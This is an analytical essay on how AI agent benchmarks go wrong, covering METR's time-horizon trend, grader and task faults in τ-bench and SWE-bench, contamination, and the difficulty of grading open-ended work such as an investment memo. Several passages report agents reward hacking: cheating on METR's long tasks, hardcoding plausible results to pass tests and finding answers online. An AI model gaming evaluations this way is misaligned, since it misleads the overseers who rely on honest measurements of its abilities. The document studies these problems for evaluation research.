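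Changing the tasks affects the growth rate more than any of these statistical refinements. When METR moved to its January 2026 set, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR suspects that the added tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that the old and new sets are not independent replications, because they share 155 tasks. A separate set might have changed the growth rate more.

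We can infer even less about the future from the data. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth models to METR's results. The models match the existing data equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

### Extending the range to 200 hours

In November 2026, METR published a new set of tasks, some as long as 200 hours, nearly seven times the previous maximum. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons double every 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. That is about tenfold growth in a year, but the interval runs from about fivefold to fiftyfold. Models did worse on the update's open-ended tasks, which call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

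The new range may not be enough for long. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow fivefold, to 200 hours, in a little over eight months. METR would start to run short of informative failures well before then.

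It is also unclear what a horizon of several hundred hours would mean. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that long projects are easier to break up than short ones. Several people couldn't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, but a month-long software project divides naturally into parts. A team of agents that could each handle 80-hour tasks might therefore complete much longer projects. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a project well is itself a long task that requires understanding the whole. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may not keep rising with length at the same rate beyond 30 hours, and that another flat stretch like the one between two and 30 minutes would make horizons rise sharply without much gain in ability.

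### METR's replies to its critics

The METR author accepts many of the criticisms and says that people overstate the precision of the horizons. He writes that he has "no idea" whether the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and he thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. But he defends the long-run slope and the general approach of converting benchmark results into human time. Because tasks and baselines were so expensive, the project did only the work needed to establish a robust trend, and he admits that the shortage of tasks longer than two hours has become a problem.

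Other critics doubt that the tasks represent real work. METR replies, in part, that it never claimed they did. It describes the horizon as specific to self-contained software tasks with clear instructions, and its follow-up work found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that extrapolations of METR's trend far exceed what OpenAI and Google measure in their internal work.

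METR also reports exponential growth in other fields. A critic writing in Transformer replies that the other benchmarks share the weaknesses of METR's own, including guessed task lengths, unrealistic tasks and heavy training by AI companies on similar problems. This is a good reason not to treat the other trends as independent confirmation, but a bias that inflated every model's results equally would not change the growth rate. To explain the trend, the bias would have to grow over time, which could happen if companies trained harder on this kind of task each year. METR's author acknowledges that any task a program can grade can also be used for training. The reanalyses cannot test for this because they all use the same tasks.

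### Ranking models without bounding them

A nearly saturated benchmark can still show which of two agents is better. Suppose agent A solves 218 of 228 tasks and agent B solves 206, all of which A also solves. If the agents were equally good and the tasks independent, all 12 tasks on which they differ would favour the same agent in only about one in 2,000 comparisons. Both agents attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard selection has little effect on the comparison.

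We can learn very little from the same results about the limit of A's ability. Its ten failures might be scattered across short and long tasks, and some might come from faulty graders. A might start to fail regularly on tasks that take 50 hours or 500, and the benchmark can't distinguish between these cases.

Safety decisions often depend on knowing that limit. A company can argue that a model is too weak to carry out a dangerous project by showing that it fails easier tasks of the same kind. Such failures don't prove inability, but once the model passes the easier tasks, the company can't make the argument at all. It then has to build harder tasks or rely on other evidence, such as the strength of its safeguards.

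Some policies use thresholds based on the pace of progress instead. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when overall capabilities improve, or are about to improve, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing the research. This threshold does not require an upper limit on ability, but it does require a precise estimate of recent growth, which is the part of the trend that benchmarks measure least well.

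Time horizons alone can't show whether progress has crossed this threshold. If we take METR's original doubling time of seven months as the earlier rate, progress twice as fast would mean a doubling time of 3.5 months. METR now estimates 3.6 months, but the interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months means the pace could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.3 times the earlier one. Cotra believes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, based on a separate METR investigation inside the company.

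## How do expert-written benchmarks go wrong?

The intervals in the last section allow for luck in the choice of tasks, but they assume the grader is right about every run. Audits of well-known benchmarks keep finding grader errors. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) names two conditions for a sound benchmark. It has task validity if an agent can solve each task exactly when it has the ability being tested, which rules out impossible tasks and shortcuts. It has outcome validity if the grader passes every correct result and no incorrect ones.

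Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these conditions into specific checks, such as whether the agent can access the reference answers and whether a guess could pass. It also covers reporting. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

### Missing instructions and wrong answer keys

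In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop, and a program checks whether the company's database ends in the expected state. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025) reviewed all 165 tasks by hand and found that the customer's instructions lacked necessary detail in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. One customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the grader accepts only one of them. Other tasks had wrong answer keys, including one that had the agent exchange a product for the same product, which the shop's policy forbids. The researchers estimate that faults in the data capped scores at roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks.

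They corrected the tasks and retested three models, with these results for the airline:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

Correcting the tasks moved GPT-5 from last place to first. The original ranking meant little, since a score on 50 tasks has a standard error of about seven points, but GPT-5's new lead over Qwen3 was 20 points. Some of the improvement may come from making the tasks easier rather than fairer, because the researchers also added detail to the customers' instructions. Real customers say "the credit card", and a good agent asks which one they mean. To test fairly whether an agent asks, a benchmark needs a simulated customer who knows the answer.

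SWE-bench Verified had similar faults, even though experts had already screened it. It is a set of 500 software repair tasks, graded with hidden tests written for the original human fix. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the older SWE-bench and dropping the unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

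OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description did not specify. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. In one of these tasks, the original programmer had fixed three problems together, and the tests cover all three although the description mentions only one.

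The three experts who approached each of these tasks in 2024 probably missed so much partly because they had no strong agents' attempts to look at. The same thing happened with CORE-Bench, a set of tasks in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) reports that when the benchmark came out, the top score was around 20% and grading errors were much less apparent. The errors showed up once agents began solving tasks by correct methods that the designers had not expected.

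### Faulty tasks near the ceiling

Faulty tasks matter little while agents are weak, because a weak agent would fail most of them even if they were fixed. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and 25 of them are unsolvable. A model that scores 93% fails 35 tasks, including the 25 unsolvable ones. In general, if a fraction *f* of the tasks is unsolvable and the model scores *s*, the unsolvable tasks account for *f*/(1 − *s*) of its failures.

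| Reported score | Failures | Failures on unsolvable tasks | Share | Success on the 475 sound tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 25 | 10% | 52.6% |
| 80% | 100 | 25 | 25% | 84.2% |
| 93% | 35 | 25 | 71% | 97.9% |
| 95% | 25 | 25 | 100% | 100% |

Faulty tasks also hide differences between strong models. On a 500-task benchmark, a model that scores 93% fails 35 tasks and one that scores 91% fails 45. If 25 of each model's failures are on faulty tasks, the weaker model fails 20 sound tasks and the stronger one fails 10, a twofold difference that appears as only two percentage points in their scores.

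The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The record was 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit, so these tasks could have accounted for most of the best model's failures.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. Of those, AI agents supervised by humans judged 200 broken, and a separate panel of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. Both counts exclude any broken tasks that the filter missed. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

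The best models had meanwhile reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, which would be impossible if 30% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some of the broken tasks are instead too easy. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the main fault engineers named most often was weak tests, which let incomplete work pass. About 25% of the tasks have other faults, which is more than the roughly 20% that the best models fail, so models must be passing some tasks whose tests demand things the instructions omit. They may guess the missing detail from the surrounding code or have seen the answer.

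### Contamination

OpenAI found good evidence that models had been trained on answers to SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 the description, reference fix and tests for each task, then had GPT-5 prompt three other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the same information over 15 turns. All three reproduced the reference fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the problem and the new line of code that solved it.

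This test shows that the models remember some tasks, but not how much this raises their scores. A stronger clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software introduced it. The record score had risen by only six points, or 30 tasks, in the previous six months, so remembering a few dozen tasks would be enough to distort the comparison between leading models. Unfair tests make contamination worse, because an agent that has seen the answer can pass them when an equally skilled agent that hasn't seen it cannot.

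Answers can also leak during the test itself. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, a total of 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They used a language model to search the records of the runs for suspicious behaviour and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. They also discovered that a harness in τ-bench's official repository included real test tasks among its worked examples, so they had to discard the runs that used it.

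### Passing without doing the work

Some graders pass agents that do nothing. Zhu and colleagues point out that 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline treats as unchangeable. The agent should refuse these requests, but the grader checks only that the database is unchanged. An agent that returns empty replies therefore scores 38%, slightly more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

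Other graders check too little. KernelBench requires fast code for graphics processors and tests it on random numbers, but always in arrays of the same shape and memory layout. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflates the rate of correct solutions by 31 percentage points. Even a few undeserved passes can change the rankings when scores are close. They cite earlier work showing that agents could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks with incorrect repairs, and that 24% of the top 50 positions on its leaderboard were wrong as a result. These figures count only incorrect code, so they exclude correct code that a maintainer would reject.

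Reward hacking makes such gaps a bigger problem, because a capable agent can find them by itself. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's risk report of May 2026 estimated that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks that take people more than eight hours were illegitimate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes these as runs in which the agent "had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated". If an agent appeared to succeed on half of such tasks and at least 16% of those successes were illegitimate, its honest success rate would be at most 42%.

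Once evaluators have found cheating, they still have to decide how to score it. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. Counting those runs as failures, its usual practice, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. An agent that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so scoring the run as a failure may be too harsh. But leaving the runs out removes the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR also believes the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often agents cheat, so the cheating may depend partly on the test itself.

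Reading the records of an agent's run reveals problems that a pass-or-fail score can't. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests, and others that booked flights with the wrong credit card. An ordinary grader gives the same zero to an agent that leaks a customer's card details as to one that declines to answer.

### Moving websites and changing harnesses

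A task can also break after it is written. By 2025, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 OSWorld tasks that use the Chrome browser. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. That is the largest possible effect, because it assumes the agent would have passed all 13 broken tasks.

Freezing the software helps but doesn't remove the problem. The software for each Terminal-Bench task was frozen in advance, but Terminal-Bench (2026) still reports repairs to 28 of its 89 tasks. Nine had broken because something they fetched from the internet had changed. Eight more gave the agent too little memory, time or other resources for at least one valid approach. After the repairs, the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness rose by 12.1%, and every task was solved by at least one agent.

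In three of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. Agents can recover from such obstacles, so the obstacles may not have caused all of these failures. Still, the figure suggests that evaluators should examine many failures more closely before attributing them to the model.

Switching harnesses can change a score more than switching to a newer model does. In the standard harness for CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%, while its predecessor, Opus 4.1, scored 51%. In Claude Code the ranking reversed, with Opus 4.5 scoring 78% and Opus 4.1 scoring almost ten points lower than it had in the standard harness. The CORE-Bench team could not explain the difference. It suspected that Anthropic had tuned the newer model to work with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions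 written for weaker models were now hindering the newer one.

The cost of running a benchmark also varies with the model and harness. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, Kapoor and colleagues spent $171 on GPT-5 in one harness and $1,577 on Claude Sonnet 4 in another, and the scores were two points apart. Harnesses built for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one. They did so in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Using one harness for all models keeps the conditions equal but may handicap some models. Letting each developer choose a harness comes closer to what customers will use, but then nobody can tell how much of the score is due to the model.

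### Practice on the same kind of task

Contamination checks look for memorized tasks, so they can't detect whether a model has practised on thousands of similar ones. SWE-bench Pro draws its tasks by program from the history of code repositories, and a model developer could use the same method on other repositories to produce similar training tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that gain surely reflects better programming, but the benchmark can't show how much of it would carry over to different kinds of work.

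*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of overfitting. The paper adds new tasks to τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, using the same environments and tools. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 82% and 94% on the existing tasks, depending on the environment, but between 28% and 61% on the new ones. The new tasks require more than twice as many distinct combinations of tools, so the old ones covered only a narrow part of what the environments allow. But the new tasks are also deliberately harder, with vague customers and misleading database records, so the drop is consistent with overfitting but doesn't prove it. A cleaner test would use new tasks that people find as difficult as the old ones.

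### What upkeep costs

Most of these faults have a remedy, but nearly all the remedies make scores harder to compare. The obvious first step is to audit the benchmark. AI agents have made this easier because they can run the tests and inspect the code for every suspect task, although OpenAI's agents were more lenient than its engineers. Auditors tend to start with the tasks that agents fail, so they find correct work that the grader rejected more readily than bad work that it accepted, and scores tend to rise. In CORE-Bench, the score of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code rose from 78% to 95% after people reviewed its answers, credited eight that the grader had marked wrong and removed one task that depended on a dead link. An older agent's score isn't comparable until someone reviews its answers in the same way.

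Removing bad tasks is simpler than repairing them, but it makes a small benchmark's scores less precise. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and directs readers to the other 26. Using only those 26 tasks raises the standard error of a 50% score from about 7 percentage points to about 10.

Version numbers at least let readers see which scores are comparable. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has added many corrections from users to the official tasks. According to systems-analysis.ru, the maintainers released corrected task sets in March 2026 as part of τ³-bench and marked the original repository as outdated. Comparing old scores with new ones requires rerunning the older models, at least on the tasks that changed. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the average cost of one evaluation ranged from $13 to more than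 $450 depending on the benchmark, and the team skipped one model on Online Mind2Web because it expected the run to cost about $20,000.

Benchmark makers can guard against contamination by keeping tasks private. CORE-Bench's team held back a second set of papers to use once an agent passed 80% on the first. But outsiders can't check private tasks, and they find many of the faults in benchmarks. Work by the AI company Z.AI contributed to 11 of Terminal-Bench's 28 repairs, and Nicholas Carlini, who was not on the CORE-Bench team, found CORE-Bench's grading errors.

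For public tasks, OpenAI recommends password protection and canaries, which are unique strings that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. Canaries work only if developers look for them and nobody copies the tasks without the string. They would not have kept SWE-bench Verified out of training data, because its problems and fixes were already public in the original repositories.

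The last resort is to retire the benchmark. The leaderboard now lists CORE-Bench Hard as solved, and OpenAI has abandoned SWE-bench Verified. Retiring a benchmark stops the misleading scores but also cuts off the record of progress, and the replacement may be no better, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Pro.

### What more care can fix

Benchmark makers can fix wrong answer keys, missing details, weak tests and reference answers that agents can access by taking more care. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a set of hacking tasks, and removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points. Later benchmark makers have adopted the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) uses its headings to report on the paper's own benchmark and states that the benchmark lacks a human baseline. Such reports help readers see where to look for problems, but the makers are assessing their own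 work.

Careful benchmarks are expensive to write. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a coding benchmark for which software maintainers wrote tasks about their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each. Cognition reports that the benchmark accepts bad work 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro. At the $150 an hour assumed earlier, 40 hours of work costs $6,000 a task, or $3 million for a benchmark the size of SWE-bench Verified.

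A fixed, public, automatically graded set of tasks will eventually become unreliable, however carefully it is built. Its tasks will end up in training data, developers will practise on similar ones, and agents will get better at finding whatever the grader fails to check. Keeping tasks private and replacing them regularly slows this down, but private tasks are harder for outsiders to examine, and replacing tasks makes scores harder to compare over time.

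Some faults in expert-written benchmarks can be fixed, but only when someone can specify what counts as a correct result. In one τ-bench booking task, the answer key accepted only one number of bags. Cuadron and colleagues fixed it by listing every total that the airline's policy permitted (zero, three, six or nine). The same fix would not work for an investment memo, because nobody could list every acceptable memo.

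## Why do tasks without a correctness check resist grading?

A program can grade part of the investment memo and an expert can grade more of it by reading, but some of it stays uncertain until long after the firm has acted on the advice. Suppose the seller wants $16 million for the company. The folder shows that 40% of the company's revenue comes from one customer, whose contract lets it leave if the company is sold. The agent's memo recommends buying the company.

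| Question about the memo | Who or what can answer it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Do the figures match the accounts and add up? | A program | At once |
| Does each quotation appear in the document it cites? | A program | At once |
| Is the memo within the page limit? | A program | At once |
| Does it mention that the largest customer could leave? | An expert who has read the contracts | Hours |
| Does it treat the seller's forecast with enough suspicion? | An expert, though another might disagree | Hours |
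| Does the recommendation follow from the analysis? | An expert, though another might disagree | Hours |
| Did the customer leave? | Later events | Months or years |
| Was buying the company a good decision? | Later events, and only in part | Years |

A memo that copied every figure correctly but never mentioned the contract would pass all the automatic checks, even though acting on that memo could cost the firm millions. One wrong total would make a memo fail a check, even if its analysis was the best of the batch.

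### Obstacles to grading the rest

Several recommendations can be well supported, so the grader has to follow each memo's own argument, and grading one memo helps only partly with the next.

Evaluators also discover some requirements only when a memo fails to meet them. A partner may never have thought to ask that a memo state what would change its recommendation, but will notice at once if it doesn't. Evaluators can add each requirement to the instruction after they discover it, but then the agent no longer has to work it out, and working out such requirements is part of what the firm wanted from a good analyst.

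Experts may disagree even after reading everything carefully. A cautious partner and a bold one can accept the same facts and reach opposite verdicts on the memo because they disagree about how much risk the firm should take, which more careful grading would not settle.

Good grading can also take nearly as long as the work. Checking what a memo says is fairly quick, but the grader has to know the folder to notice what the memo left out. Suppose learning the folder takes ten hours per task and grading each memo takes another hour. With 50 tasks, five systems and three runs each, experts would spend 500 hours on the folders and 750 on the memos. At the $150 an hour assumed earlier, grading would cost $187,500, or 25 times the $7,500 cost of the runs at $10 each. Having a second expert grade everything, which evaluators need in order to measure disagreement, would double the grading cost. Each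 new model would add 150 memos to grade.

Waiting for the outcome avoids the disagreement but introduces luck, since a sensible purchase can fail and a foolish one can succeed. Suppose purchases turn out well 60% of the time on one agent's advice and 50% of the time on another's. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, evaluators would need this many outcomes from each agent:

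**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385**

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and 80% standards. Few firms buy 385 companies, and both agents would be obsolete before the results came in. When an agent advises against a purchase and the firm agrees, the advice is even harder to judge because nobody learns how the purchase would have gone.

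### Code that passes its tests

Software projects are a good place to measure how far a partial check can mislead, because they have both automatic tests and maintainers who decide which changes to accept. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with a full review of the same code. METR wanted to explain why experienced developers in an earlier trial had worked more slowly with AI tools, even though agents were doing well on benchmarks.

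METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent worked without seeing the tests that came with the human solutions. It passed those tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points, excluding several runs in which it had found the human solution online.

METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches (proposed code changes) for five kinds of fault and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

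| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The last four rows matter most for evaluation. Patches that passed the tests had nearly as many of the other faults as patches that failed, so evaluators could infer little about the rest of the work from the test results.

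Four passing patches is a small sample, however. Even if maintainers would accept 60% of such patches, they would reject four in a row about once in 40 tries. METR cautioned against taking the absolute numbers too seriously. The two projects also have unusually high standards, and METR used a basic harness. The passing patches were still useful, since the researchers estimated that fixing one would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original work took.

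For a larger comparison, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged, and they did not know which patches came from AI. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

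The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had once accepted all of them. They rated around 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches, but a pass-or-fail grade depends on those.

To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 points lower with maintainers than on the tests, compared with 35 points before it, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally inconsistent when judging human and AI patches. The 68% also has a standard error of about seven points, which METR's margins of error don't include.

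Some rejected patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, and others were just badly written. Code quality can improve with little effect on a test score. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but the maintainers found the code from Sonnet 4.5, the newer model, noticeably better. GPT-5 passed 61, but its code quality was much worse than that of either Claude model.

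The opposite error, rejecting valid work, was rare. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, from 27 tasks, and found valid work on only one task. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many more unfair tests, but it focused on tasks that a strong model kept failing.

It is less clear whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is not evidence of a trend. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise after a first review, and better prompts might have fixed many of the problems.

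### Messier tasks

Both comparisons kept the tasks the same and changed the grader. METR's first time-horizon study, from 2025, looked at how the tasks differ from ordinary work. METR scored the longer tasks on 16 features that make work "messy", such as a changing environment, irreversible mistakes, and unstated success criteria. Among tasks that take people equally long, agents did worse on the messier ones. But their success rates rose about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones, so the study gave no sign that progress on messy work had stalled.

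None of those tasks was very messy. The messiest scored eight out of 16, and METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15. The similar speeds are therefore weak evidence about work like the memo. This supports part of Witkin's argument in *Against the METR graph* against treating the benchmark as a bellwether of AI capabilities.

More recent evidence is consistent with this. Newsroom America reports that in November 2026, OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. But the employees' tasks were both harder and less verifiable, so the comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of verifiability.

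### Testing judgement directly

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks that call for judgement in AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers are sensible graders because they would use the designs themselves, but this grading is expensive because few people are qualified to do it.

Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, writes that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It adds that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is lower than real usefulness, or if the staff did not count a borderline design as useful.

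Verdicts like these can show that one model is better than another, but they don't give a doubling time, because the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" could be large or small. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophers still disagree about the conclusions, but experts can rate how good an argument is without settling who is right. LMCA, a dataset from the non-profit Redwood Research, uses such ratings. The research group Epoch AI describes it as 560 texts that each defend a position, with 1,461 arguments against those positions. Experts rated each argument, and a model's score is the correlation between its own ratings and theirs.

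Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) made LMCA the main part of a set of three benchmarks for reasoning about questions that experiments can't readily settle. They want to know whether AI could help people understand and manage the risks of AI, since much of that work involves this kind of argument. Their approach makes a very open subject measurable, but the dataset has only 2,140 expert ratings, about 1.5 per argument, so more than half of the arguments were rated by only one expert. When a model disagrees with that expert, nobody can tell whether the model is wrong or whether a second expert would have agreed with it.

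Scoring by agreement also penalises a model that judges arguments better than the experts do. As models approach expert level, it becomes harder to tell whether a disagreement is the model's mistake or the experts'. The task also requires coming up with arguments, not just rating them. A model might recognise a strong objection to the investment memo but never think of it while writing the memo.

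### Closing an open question

Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by rewriting an open question to have a single correct answer. LiveAgentBench, a benchmark built from real users' questions, does this with its open questions. The grader then only has to compare the agent's answer with the reference answer, which takes little effort and gives the same result every time.

For the memo, "Should we buy this company?" might become "Which customer can end its contract if the company is sold?" A program can grade the answer by looking for one name. But the agent now knows from the question that such a contract exists, so it can search the folder for the relevant clause and stop. In the original task, it had to suspect that a contract might matter, decide which contracts to read, recognise the clause as a threat to the deal, and weigh that threat against everything else in the folder. The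 closed version tests whether the agent can find a fact, so an agent could answer it perfectly and still write a memo that ignores the contract.

More closed questions would cover more of the folder, but each one would reveal something else an analyst should have noticed. Asking them after the agent has finished the memo would avoid the hints, but the answers would show what the agent can find when prompted. The evaluators would still have to read the memo to see whether it used those facts.

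### How far can we break the memo into checkable parts?

An optimist could reply that no task is wholly open, and that a patient evaluator can break most work into checkable parts. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) makes the related argument that verifiability is a matter of degree, and that the usual training methods still work on tasks that are harder to check, only more slowly. He also argues that models carry over skills from verifiable tasks to less verifiable ones, and are just a couple of years behind on the latter.

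His evidence includes several measurements of open-ended work. Extending the trend on LMCA since 2023, he expects models to match human experts in the first half of 2028. He also describes a test of research taste in which a model designs experiments to improve another model. The test measures taste by how much computing power the model needs to reach a given result, with less indicating better taste. On Harvey LAB, the set of legal tasks, he reports that GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. These figures come from separate leaderboard pages, one labelled version 1, so they may not be directly comparable.

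These examples are good evidence against the claim that AI improves only where a program can check the answer, but weaker evidence about how fast it improves elsewhere. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have accelerated in the same way. Todd thinks that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing might be improving more slowly than average. His examples also avoid some of the obstacles to grading the memo. The test of research taste works because a computer can run the proposed experiment and measure the result, but a firm can't buy the same company several times to compare the advice of different agents.

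Breaking the memo into parts helps with grading, even for parts that a program cannot check. An expert who knows the folder can list its main traps in advance, such as the contract and the seller's forecast, and then quickly check each memo against the list. The expert has to do much of the analysis to write the list, but can reuse the list for every agent. The list will miss good points that the expert did not think of.

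The recommendation is harder to break up. Suppose the company is worth $20 million if its largest customer stays and $10 million if that customer leaves. One memo puts the chance of leaving at 30%, values the company at $17 million and recommends paying the $16 million. Another puts the chance at 60%, values the company at $14 million and recommends walking away. A program can confirm that both calculations are correct, and both memos mention the contract, so they pass the same checks. They give opposite advice because they use different estimates of the chance that the customer leaves, and nothing in the folder gives that number.

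An expert can judge whether each memo gives good reasons for its estimate. For example, the emails might show that the customer is unhappy, which would make 30% look too low. But two experts could read the same emails differently, and the customer's eventual choice won't show which expert was right, because either choice is consistent with both estimates. Evaluators could collect many of an agent's estimates and wait for the outcomes to check whether the estimates are right on average, but that wouldn't tell them which of these two memos deserved the higher grade.

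## How do rubrics and AI judges grade open-ended work, and how far can they be trusted?

One common way to grade open-ended work is with a rubric, a list of separate criteria, usually weighted. An expert who lists the traps in the investment memo's folder has already written part of one. The other common method is to compare two pieces of work and pick the better one. A person or an AI judge (a language model used as a grader) can use either method. AI judges cost far less than experts and sometimes agree with them almost as often as experts agree with each other, but they also make errors that may not show up in agreement figures.

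### Weighted rubrics

To grade the memo with a rubric, an expert first writes criteria that each have a yes-or-no answer and gives each one a weight. A grader then marks every criterion. The score is the weight of the criteria that the memo meets, divided by the total weight:

**S = Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ**

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of criterion *i*, and *x*ᵢ is one if the memo meets it and zero otherwise.

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
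|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that the largest customer can leave after a sale | 10 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the seller's forecast may be too high | 6 | Yes | No |
| Makes a recommendation that follows from the analysis | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses figures that match the accounts | 5 | Yes | No |
| States what would change the recommendation | 4 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | **67%** | **50%** |

Memo A scores higher even though it misses the contract that could ruin the deal, because a weighted average lets several small merits make up for one fatal omission. The order would reverse only if the contract had a weight above 15.

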